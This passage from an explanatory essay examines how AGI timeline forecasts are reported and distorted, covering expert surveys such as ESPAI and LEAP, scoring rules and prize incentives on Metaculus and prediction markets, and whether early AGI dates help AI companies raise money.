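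Reporters may favour the question about tasks because it gives earlier dates, but there are other possible reasons. More than twice as many people answered it, it is easier to explain, and it sounds more like what people mean by AGI. The organisers also gave it prominence, so reporters may simply be repeating the figure at the top of an announcement. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which announced the previous round, led with 37 years until even odds of high-level machine intelligence, and admitted that this was "biasedly not including" the answers on full automation.

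That announcement also made a forecast that had hardly changed appear to move. The expected date had moved only from 2061 to 2059, and a later correction made it 2060. The announcement described the wait as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because it had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that had passed since 2016.

People sometimes choose the later date too. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader argued that experts are far more conservative than the heads of AI companies, and cited a 50% chance of automating all human jobs by 2116. The reader did not mention the survey's 2047 date, which is for tasks rather than occupations. Someone arguing that AGI is near could cite 2047 just as accurately. If this is common, people are rewarded for citing the date that fits their case, even though either date sounds more definite than the survey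 answers behind it.

### The surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in December 2024 but didn't release the full report until 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers took part, and their median date for AI solving a long-standing math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In the 2023 survey, the even-odds date for that milestone was 27 years away, or about 2050. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

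The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each month it asks new questions of a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Because the panel continues from month to month, researchers can see whether the same people have changed their minds, whereas a change in the forecast date in ESPAI could also mean that different people responded.

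*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions analysed, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people. A combined curve mixes the two, and a summary that gives only the typical expert's range leaves out the disagreement. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

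The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI in LEAP's eighth wave, which ran in April and May 2026. It uses the same definition Lee used to test the "AGI 2027" prediction, based on professionals in the top tenth and a limit of five times the human cost. A footnote instead describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, and doesn't mention cost. ESPAI's results are a good reason to be wary of such small differences in definition.

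The panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would arrive. They first gave the chance of this happening before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave the year they expected it to happen, assuming it did. The 2050 date comes from this second answer, along with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and a median year of 2047.

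Many readers will take a median of 2050 to mean that the experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050. But the 50% applies only to the futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that happening gives the overall figures:

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

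The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises in a straight line. This conversion is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The Forecasting Research Institute explains the condition clearly in its text but omits it from the heading above, which gives the median forecast for AGI as "by 2050". A reporter who wrote "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be following the heading closely but presenting a 40% chance as an expectation.

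LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are dates for different milestones, so their closeness doesn't mean that the surveys confirm each other. ESPAI's milestone includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's excludes physical work and lets machines cost five times as much as people, though it compares them with better workers. On balance LEAP's milestone seems easier, and its experts answered after two and a half more years of fast progress, so one would expect their date to be much earlier. Perhaps LEAP's experts are more cautious than ESPAI's respondents, or expect the panel to take a long time to agree that AGI has arrived. The two surveys also combine individual answers differently.

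The eighth wave also repeated a question from LEAP's first wave, which asked panelists to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average among experts who answered both times rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Some individual forecasts changed much more. Of the panelists who took part in both waves, 15% raised their forecast by more than a whole level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

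## How forecasting platforms score narrow and wide forecasts

ESPAI offered researchers payment for taking part, whether or not their forecasts proved right, while forecasting platforms reward accuracy. On Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, users enter probabilities and receive points once the outcome is known. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, they bet money. The basic formulas on these sites mostly don't reward forecasts for being narrow, which would directly encourage false precision, but prizes and deadlines sometimes give users a reason to narrow a forecast or predict an earlier date.

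### Why the log score rewards honest width

If a forecaster earns points equal to the probability she put on whatever happened, she can score higher by overstating her confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a die. Someone who knows that a six has a 17% chance averages 0.72 points per roll if she reports 17%, but 0.80 if she reports 5%. If she were forecasting a date under this rule, she would score highest on average by putting 100% on the year she thought most likely, even if she thought that year had only a 10% chance.

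The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If the event happens, a forecast of 100% scores 0, 50% scores −0.69 and 1% scores −4.61, so scores nearer zero are better. On the die, the honest forecast of 17% now averages −0.45 and the forecast of 5% averages −0.54.

The proof that honesty always wins on average is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, but reports q₁, q₂, … qₙ. Her expected score is

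p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + … + pₙ ln qₙ

and it differs from the score she would expect from an honest report by

p₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + p₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + … + pₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ).

For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. The difference is therefore at most (q₁ − p₁) + (q₂ − p₂) + … + (qₙ − pₙ). That sum is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 100%. Any report other than the honest one scores lower on average, so the log score is a proper scoring rule.

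Suppose that an event is certain to happen in one of 20 years. A wide forecast gives each year 5% and scores ln 0.05, or −3.00, whichever year the event happens. A narrow forecast gives three of the years 30% each and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 17, about 0.6% each. It scores −1.20 if the event happens in one of the three years and −5.14 if it doesn't. If the event has probability c of happening in those three years, the narrow forecast's expected score is −1.20c − 5.14(1 − c), which is better than −3.00 only when c is more than about 54%.

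Someone who gives the three years 60% would therefore expect a better score from the narrow forecast than from the wide one, and a better score still from reporting 60%. The table gives the expected scores, assuming she divides the 60% evenly among the three years and the remaining 40% evenly among the other 17.

| Her real belief in the three years | Reports the wide forecast | Reports the narrow forecast | Reports her belief |
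|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −3.00 | −4.55 | −3.00 |
| 40% | −3.00 | −3.56 | −2.81 |
| 60% | −3.00 | −2.78 | −2.47 |
| 90% | −3.00 | −1.60 | −1.60 |

Her average score worsens by 1.55 if she reports 90% when she believes 15%, and by 1.40 if she reports 15% when she believes 90%. In this example, the scoring rule penalizes false precision and false modesty about equally on average. But even if every year is equally likely, the narrow forecaster beats the wide one 15% of the time, so an overconfident forecaster often gets the best score on a single question.

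### How Metaculus turns the log score into points

The Baseline score is a rescaled log score. Spreading probability evenly over all the answers earns 0, and a perfect forecast on a yes-or-no question earns 100. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect to score +28 if she reports 80%, +21 if she reports 90%, and −34 if she reports 99%.

For dates, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the probability density, which measures how concentrated a forecaster's probability is around the date when the event happened. An even spread over the question's whole range has a density of about 1. Metaculus adds a thin even layer, of density 0.01, to every forecast, which prevents a score of minus infinity. In the 20-year example, the layer puts about 0.05% on each year. A forecaster who names a single year then scores −0.01 if she is right and −7.60 if she is wrong, so naming a year scores better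 on average than the even spread only if the event has more than about a 61% chance of happening that year.

Metaculus also caps the density at about 35, so on an evenly spaced 20-year scale, a forecaster can't put all her probability into less than about seven months.

If the event happens after the question's last date, Metaculus scores the forecast as though the question had been "Will it happen after that date?" A forecaster who put 30% beyond the range is scored on that 30%, regardless of how much later she expected the event. This suits AGI forecasts, which often include a chance of "much later, or never" that nobody can usefully divide into years.

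The Peer score is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. If the wide and narrow forecasters from the example were the only two, the narrow one would get +179 or −214, and the wide one would get the opposite. A large Peer score requires disagreeing with other people, but inventing a disagreement doesn't raise a forecaster's expected score. She can't change what the others entered, so subtracting their average doesn't change which forecast is best for her to report.

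### Questions that can only end early one way

Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, counting the time before a forecaster joins as zero. Someone who joins a five-day question on the second day and then gets daily scores of −32, +49, +49 and +68 ends up with +27. This rewards people for forecasting early and updating when they change their minds.

Some questions can resolve early with one answer but not the other. The FAQ's example is "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" A landing would immediately resolve the question as "yes", but it can't resolve as "no" until 2030. If scores were averaged only over the days before resolution, a forecaster could exploit this by predicting nearly 100% at the start and lowering her forecast later. Only her high forecasts would count if a landing happened early, while years of sensible forecasts would dilute them if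 it didn't. Metaculus prevents this by counting each day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as a zero in the average.

Good Judgment Open, from which the company Good Judgment recruits superforecasters, had no such protection when Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined it. It used the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Their example is an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, and the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster who enters p for the two weeks and 0 afterwards has an expected penalty of

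0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is smallest when p is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. The rule rewards her for reporting 74% when she believes 10%.

Sempere and Lawsen give a more extreme example, in which an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. They put the best report at 99.86%, but they seem to have entered the 1% as 1 instead of 0.01. The correct answer is about 88%, which is still far above 1%. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it with the US intelligence research agency that ran the original tournament, but the other participants had voted against fixing it. The private platform that superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule. It is unclear whether the public platform has since changed its rule.

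"Will AGI arrive before 2030?" is like the Moon question because it can resolve yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve no only at the deadline. On a platform without the zeros, the rule would reward people for overstating the chance that AGI is close.

### How prizes undo a proper rule

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. Most contests, however, give the prize to whoever scores highest, which can reward exaggeration. Suppose ten people enter a contest with one yes-or-no question, and all of them believe "yes" has a 70% chance. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance in the draw for the prize. If one of them reports 99% instead, she wins outright 70% of the time. Her expected log score falls from −0.61 to −1.39, but the prize doesn't depend on her expected score. If the others copy her,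 there is still a reason to deviate, because a contestant who reports anything lower than 99% wins outright 30% of the time.

The same thing happens with dates. If a hundred people all think 20 different years are equally likely and report that forecast, each has a 1% chance of winning the prize. Someone who instead puts all their probability on three of those years has a 15% chance.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two forecasters care partly about their score and partly about beating each other. When rank matters to them, they typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Rank also influences forecasts in real contests. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely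 entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can strictly reward honesty in every case if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is to hold a lottery for each question, with chances based on the forecasters' scores and set so that each forecaster has the best chance of winning if she reports honestly. In the version for many independent questions, whoever wins the most lotteries takes the prize, and the chance that this is the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Organisers still have reasons to prefer ordinary contests, since one large prize attracts more publicity than hundreds of small payments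 and is cheaper to administer.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated how much a contestant could gain by distorting her forecasts. They entered one forecaster, who knew the true distributions, in a tournament of five questions against 30 weaker players. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Changing the centre and width of one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and changing the widths of two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, she had much less to gain from distorting one forecast. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the players most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who moved their forecast nearest 50% to 0% or 100% at random. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worst, behind even the unskilled ones.

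Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honest forecasts don't always give the best chance of winning, even when there are many questions, contrary to what forecasters have commonly assumed. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and her rivals know nothing and report 50%. She improves her chance of winning by moving her forecasts halfway towards theirs. When 32 events each have a 90% chance of happening, reporting 90% keeps her ahead if up to nine of them fail to happen, while reporting 70% keeps her ahead if up to twelve do.

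The gain in this case is tiny, since ten or more upsets would happen less than once in a thousand contests, but the result shows that contests don't always favour extreme forecasts. Players who are behind gain from taking risks, while a player far in front gains from staying close to the others. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks she could win and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

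### Metaculus's squared scores

Metaculus divides its tournament prizes among many people. Since March 2024, each contestant has received a share proportional to the square of her total Peer score, or nothing if the total is negative. Metaculus describes this formula as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim for long tournaments and for strong players. Take a contestant who is sure of M points from her other questions. On the last question, she and everyone else believe 70%. If she reports 70%, her Peer score on it is 0 and her prize is proportional to M². If she reports 90%, she gains 25 points with probability 70% and loses 110 with probability 30%. As long as M is at least 110, her expected prize is then proportional to

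0.7 × (M + 25)² + 0.3 × (M − 110)²

which is larger than M² when M is below about 132. With 100 points in hand, where a loss would leave her with no prize at all, exaggerating still raises her expected prize by about 10%. With 500, it lowers it by about 5%. The median Peer score on a yes-or-no question was only +2 in Metaculus's 2023 figures, so a typical forecaster would need 66 questions to collect 132 points.

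Squaring can also reward wide forecasts. The same contestant would gain by reporting 50% if M is below about 96. Any departure from the crowd makes her Peer score more variable, and when she has few points, squaring makes the gain from that variation larger than the loss. In a small tournament on AI dates, a forecaster could therefore profit from being either much less or much more certain than everyone else.

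Questions are less likely to be independent when they are all about AI. If progress speeds up, scores on dozens of tests may rise together, so someone who bets on fast progress in 40 questions has made something closer to one large bet than 40 separate ones. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving less weight to highly correlated questions.

The previous system was worse because it favoured extreme forecasts however many questions there were. Each prize depended on the exponential of the contestant's total score, multiplied by the share of the time she had a forecast standing. The exponential undid the logarithm in the score, so the system paid a contestant with a small share of the pool roughly in proportion to the probability she had put on what happened, as the faulty rule in the die example did.

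### Picking questions and copying the crowd

Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing what to forecast. Sempere and Lawsen proved that someone graded on her average Brier score should skip any question on which she expects to score worse than that average. If her average is 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), she should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. She would therefore do better to forecast whether AGI will arrive within a week than whether it will arrive by 2032.

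When a site adds up scores relative to the crowd, forecasters have an incentive to answer every question by copying the crowd's forecast. One forecaster, then among Metaculus's top 50, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within months by entering the crowd's median without any thought. Copying repeats whatever width the crowd's forecast already has, so it doesn't in itself make forecasts narrower or wider, but it does make the combined forecast slower to reflect news.

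Metaculus replaced its old points with Baseline and Peer scores in late 2023. Many tournament questions now hide the crowd's forecast for an initial period, and some give that period extra weight. Tournament totals count a skipped question as zero, so forecasters can no longer protect their average by skipping hard ones. The crowd's forecast still earns a positive Peer score because it is better than most of the forecasts that go into it. Copying it when it is visible therefore still earns forecasters a slight gain.

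### Points that arrive decades later

All these rules depend on the forecaster caring about her score when it arrives. One of the best forecasters on CSET-Foretell, a site that used Good Judgment Open's software, explained why he wouldn't. In early 2021 he was forecasting whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law within four years. A "yes" would bring him many points soon, but a "no" would take years to be scored, and by then, he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

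A forecaster who shared his attitude might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next 20 years, but care only about the points she receives in the next five. Her best report would then give each of those five years 20% and the other 15 nothing, which moves her median from ten years away to two and a half. In this case a proper scoring rule rewards a forecast that is both too early and too narrow, and the zeros that Metaculus adds after an early answer don't prevent it. His comment alone can't show how many forecasters behave this way.

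The main Metaculus questions give forecasters little incentive for false precision because few points are at stake. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020 and closes in January 2200. If it resolved in September 2027, it would have run for about 4% of its scheduled life, and the rest would count as zeros in the average score. Even a forecaster who had held the best forecast the site allows since the first day would get about 8 points out of a possible 183. Forecasters who want points would earn more by spending their time on short questions, such as those about next month's elections. The people who forecast AGI there probably do so because the subject interests them, so the scoring rule does little to make their forecasts narrower or wider.

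### What Metaculus shows for AGI

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus displayed these forecasts. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles for testing AI. The range that Metaculus prints after each median normally covers the middle half of the probability.

| Question | Median | Range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | About 1,800 |
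| First general AI | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 |
| Months from weakly general AI to superintelligence | 28.1 | 8.45 to 117 | 357 |
| Best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 | 96.5 | 94.4 to 98.3 | 755 |

In the forecast for general AI, roughly the middle half of the probability falls between late March 2028 and October 2036. That range is about eight and a half years wide, and an 80% interval would be wider. The range for the ARC-AGI-2 score, which is due within about two months, is less than four points wide. Users of the same site give narrow ranges for some questions and wide ones for others, as they should if its rules favor neither.

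Metaculus displays its medians more precisely than the forecasts justify. "8 November 2030" gives an exact day for an event that the same forecast can't place within a decade, and "28.1 months" has a decimal place although the upper end of its range is about 14 times the lower. Metaculus doesn't hide the uncertainty, since it prints the range beside the median, but a reporter in a hurry could easily quote the date alone. Earlier medians show how little the exact date means. The Decoder, a German news site about AI, reported, apparently in 2023, that the median for general AI was October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier. It also reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, and that question is still open.

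The forecast for weakly general AI put about a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, the lower end of its range, although the question was still open a month later. Some of that probability may come from people who haven't updated, since a forecast on Metaculus stands until its owner replaces it. Others may believe that a system already meets the definition but nobody has confirmed it. Confirmation could be slow for general AI too. According to The Decoder, a single system must pass a Turing test with hostile questioners, assemble something like a car from instructions, show expertise in many fields, and be able to explain what it does. An AI might meet most of these requirements years before anyone tests it on the assembly task.

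### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens by a certain date. A price of 44 cents roughly means that traders give the event a 44% chance. Someone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by trading against it, whether her forecast is narrow or wide.

Long waits weaken that incentive. Suppose a contract on AGI before a deadline costs 44 cents, betting against it costs 56, and the trader could earn 4% a year on safe bonds. If the deadline is three years away, betting against AGI beats the bonds only if she thinks its chance is below about 37%. If the deadline is ten years away, she has to think it is below about 17%. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, a price can stay far too high because correcting it isn't worth the wait. People who bet on AGI are less affected because they are paid as soon as AGI arrives. The delay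 therefore tends to leave the market's chance of early dates too high, although it doesn't favour a precise date. *Scoring Rules*, a page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, also lists as a defect that grading forecasters by profit discourages long-term questions.

The big markets therefore deal mostly in short questions with clear answers. *Mantic Monday*, a column on Alexander's blog, lists "Will scaling get us all the way to AGI?" among the important questions that Polymarket and Kalshi may be neglecting, and observes that some such questions have long horizons, some are conditional and some are hard to settle. The AGI contracts that do exist get round the difficulty by asking something easier. In Kalshi's market, as relayed by Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, "yes" wins if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. An undated copy gives these prices, from which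 the share for each period follows by subtraction:

| Announcement | Price | Share for the period |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2027 | 26% by the end of the year | 11% |
| 2028 or 2029 | 44% by the end of 2029 | 18% |
| Later or never | | 56% |

These prices are probably about a year old. They are consistent with the 11–15% that The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, for an announcement by OpenAI during the following year. They form a fairly wide distribution over when OpenAI will announce AGI. A trader could think that AGI is decades away and still buy the 2027 contract because she expects OpenAI to announce it early.

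A forecast can be hard to settle even when the event is easy to observe. The rapper Cardi B plainly took part in the halftime show at the February 2026 Super Bowl, but traders on Kalshi and Polymarket argued afterward over whether she had performed. Cohen (2026) reported in Fortune that at least one trader complained to the federal regulator. The law firm Steptoe noted that the two markets had settled similar contracts differently. Forecasts about AGI will be no easier to settle, because traders will also have to agree on what counts as AGI.

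On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and related markets deleted their account, and the remaining traders had to discuss which definition of AGI to use. One of them posted a study in which people mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so AGI had already arrived if the definition was a loose enough version of the Turing test.

The proposed replacement was the definition from Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market that requires a demanding Turing test with hostile questioning and supplies the year for a "Big Clock" on the site's AI page. The market's expected year moved from 2032 in December 2025 to 2046 in May 2026. Nothing in AI during those months obviously justified a 14-year delay, and forecasters such as Kokotajlo were moving their dates earlier. Because the clock shows only one year, readers can't tell from it that the estimate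 can move this much.

Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that people on prediction markets and Metaculus keep gaming questions' resolution criteria. He expects AI forecasters to make the markets and Metaculus less necessary, since AI now matches or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. AI forecasters might also be indifferent to prizes and leaderboards. But, like human experts, they have no track record of predicting AGI.

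### Which features favour narrow forecasts

The features differ in whether they reward a narrow forecast, an early one or one unlike other people's:

| Feature | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Log, Baseline and Peer scores, averaged over many questions | The forecaster's real width |
| Zeros after an early answer | The forecaster's real width, with no bonus for overstating near dates |
| Averages that stop at an early answer | Early dates, and too much certainty about them |
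| Prizes for the top few in a short contest | Narrow or unusual forecasts, except from a clear leader |
| Prizes proportional to squared Peer scores | Distance from the crowd for players with few points, otherwise honesty |
| A visible crowd forecast | The crowd's width |
| Points that arrive after the forecaster stops caring | Early and narrow dates |
| Money tied up until a deadline | Early dates |

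For the best-known AGI forecast, on Metaculus, the proper scores and the zeros matter most, and neither favours naming a single year. Short contests reward narrow forecasts most clearly, but a question that stays open until 2200 can't decide one. Impatience is the most likely source of distortion in the Metaculus forecast, and it would make the dates too early as well as too precise. Researchers could test for this by asking the same forecasters to predict the same date twice, once for points and once for a fixed payment.

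## Whether early and definite dates attract money

Even an excellent forecaster can earn only a few points from Metaculus's AGI questions, while an AI company that convinces investors AGI is close may raise billions of dollars. Money on that scale should tempt people to name an early year, if anything does. People who expect AGI soon do receive plenty of money, but it is much harder to show that they received it because of the date they gave, and harder still to show that giving a date without a range helped.

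### Taylor's case against early dates

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, made the best-known version of the accusation in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She began with an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying they would help people build it sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

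Taylor begins with the claim that near dates bring in funding. Someone who asks for a lot of money has to argue that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if it could succeed soon. Her example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later chose his Human Brain Project for funding planned at around a billion euros, but the simulated brain did not exist by 2019. This example is better than most because Markram's date was both early and definite. But he is only one famous winner, and to learn whether the date helped, we would also need to know how many applicants made similar promises and got nothing.

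Taylor also argued that insiders gain when AGI seems near, because other people then give them money and defer to them. This is probably true, but experts on any urgent problem benefit in the same way. Virologists, for example, gain money and standing during a real pandemic.

Her last premise is that critics face social penalties. She looked at how AI researchers on Twitter had responded to the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, and thought their complaints showed that people in the field disliked having its weaknesses discussed in public. A handful of tweets is weak evidence for that. Marcus has also benefited from his criticism in some respects. In 2023 he testified to the US Senate about AI, at the same hearing as Sam Altman.

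Taylor concluded from these premises that the dates people hear are earlier than the evidence supports. Scott Alexander replied in the comments that she had listed only pressures in one direction. He wrote that someone could list every reason people might be biased towards the Democratic Party and call the party a scam, without asking whether similar biases help the Republicans. He thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about people who believe in late dates. If so, a reader who gave a 40% chance to the view that public dates are too early, and who thinks Taylor's list would have been just as easy to write if that view were false, should still give it 40% after reading the list.

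Some incentives favor late dates. Early dates can be proved wrong sooner, which gives a cautious academic a reason to name a late one. A company that wants to avoid regulation can argue that the dangers are far away.

Taylor answered that courts hear one side at a time and still reach verdicts, because some cases are stronger than others. She doubted that she could write an equally good essay about late dates without lying. She added that finding a pressure towards late dates wouldn't remove the pressures towards early ones. That is right, but "scam" implies that the pressures towards early dates are stronger, and she hadn't measured the pressures towards late ones. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor agreed that this might be useful, but nobody seems to have done it.

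Even if Taylor is entirely right, the pressures she describes favour early dates, not narrow date ranges. The same is true of the publication biases that AI Impacts listed.

### A bet worth making at 3.3%

Early dates can also attract money without anyone exaggerating. Suppose a stake in an AI company returns 30 times its price if AGI arrives by 2030 and nothing otherwise. The stake returns more than its price on average if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 1/30, or about 3.3%. An investor who could earn 5% a year elsewhere for four years would need a chance of about 4.1%. These figures ignore risk aversion, which matters less if the stake is a small part of the investor's wealth.

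An investor who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance therefore expects to triple her money on average, although she is 90% sure she will lose it. Her median forecast for AGI could still be 2050. A journalist who saw "2030" in the company's pitch, and her large investment soon afterwards, might wrongly conclude that she thought AGI was likely by then.

The same arithmetic separates early forecasts from narrow ones. Consider two founders whose forecasts the investor accepts completely:

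| Founder's forecast | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median 2033, 80% interval 2032 to 2034 | 2% | $0.60 |
| Median 2045, 80% interval 2030 to 2080 | 10% | $3.00 |

The founder with the later median and the much wider range has the more attractive company. Narrowing the range helps only when the narrower forecast falls mostly before the deadline. Company leaders may still exaggerate, though, because a founder who persuades an investor to raise her estimate from 10% to 50% makes the stake worth five times as much to her.

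Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, made AI risk a priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, wrote that year that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution, within 20 years. Even this low probability over a long period was enough for Open Philanthropy to prioritize the risk. In 2017 it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

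### Company leaders' dates and their funding rounds

The most direct evidence that a date can be part of a sales pitch is a 2023 Anthropic fundraising presentation that TechCrunch obtained. In it, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The date gives investors a reason to invest now rather than in two years. But it is a date for winning a commercial race, not for reaching AGI, and no outsider knows whether investors would have paid less without it.

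Dario Amodei's public dates became more definite over the following years. In October 2024, he allowed that powerful AI might come much later than 2026. Four months later, in February 2025, he wrote that it would possibly come by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Anthropic announced a $3.5 billion funding round about three weeks later. The timing looks suspicious, but AI models trained to reason step by step had made large gains between his two statements, which could also have made an honest forecaster more confident. Three days after announcing the round, Anthropic made its firmest statement, telling the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

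Other companies raised money with vaguer forecasts. Safe Superintelligence, in the table below, is a company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

| Company | What its leader had said | Funding announced or reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024: superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | October 2024: $6.6 billion |
| OpenAI | January 2025: confident of knowing how to build AGI, with no year for it | March 2025: up to $40 billion |
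| Anthropic | February 2025: possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | March 2025: $3.5 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | No date in its launch announcement | April 2025: $2 billion |

The most definite forecast preceded a fairly small round, and the largest round followed a statement with no year for AGI. Four rounds can't settle whether early, definite dates attract money, since OpenAI was a bigger company than Anthropic and Sutskever was already famous, but they do show that investors will invest billions without a date. When an interviewer asked Sutskever in late 2025 how long it would take to build AI that learns as well as a person, he said 5 to 20 years.

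Timing is an especially weak guide here because these companies are nearly always raising money. Anthropic announced a $13 billion round in September 2025, six months after its previous one. If every statement made within three months before or after a round is suspicious, then so is everything Amodei said between December 2024 and December 2025.

Revenue growth is a strong rival explanation for Anthropic's rising valuation. The company's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 it had told investors the figure would soon pass $50 billion. Its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to the $965 billion given in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Revenue thus grew roughly fiftyfold while the valuation grew about sixteenfold, so investors were paying much less per dollar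 of revenue by the end. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were mainly paying for the prospect of AGI arriving soon, though hopes of AGI may still have supported the price.

### What Anthropic told public investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it made a far more cautious case than "almost certainly no later than 2030". In its prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred" (quoted in Carpenter 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*), and that it might be unable to anticipate the pace of such progress.

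The difference may be due more to legal caution than to a change of mind. American law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but this protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. A firm date is therefore risky in a prospectus, while a warning has little downside. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports about 94 pages of warnings in the company's filing.

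In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes the core of the company's business plan as AI that improves itself, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. But he thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. If he is right, the wish to raise money pushed Anthropic to sound less dramatic, the opposite of what we would expect from Taylor's argument.

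The cautious language didn't deter buyers. The sale raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026). Buyers had already heard Amodei's dates for years, so the sale isn't a clean test of a pitch without dates.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job at OpenAI, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", because more computing power and better algorithms could produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That September he founded a hedge fund of the same name.

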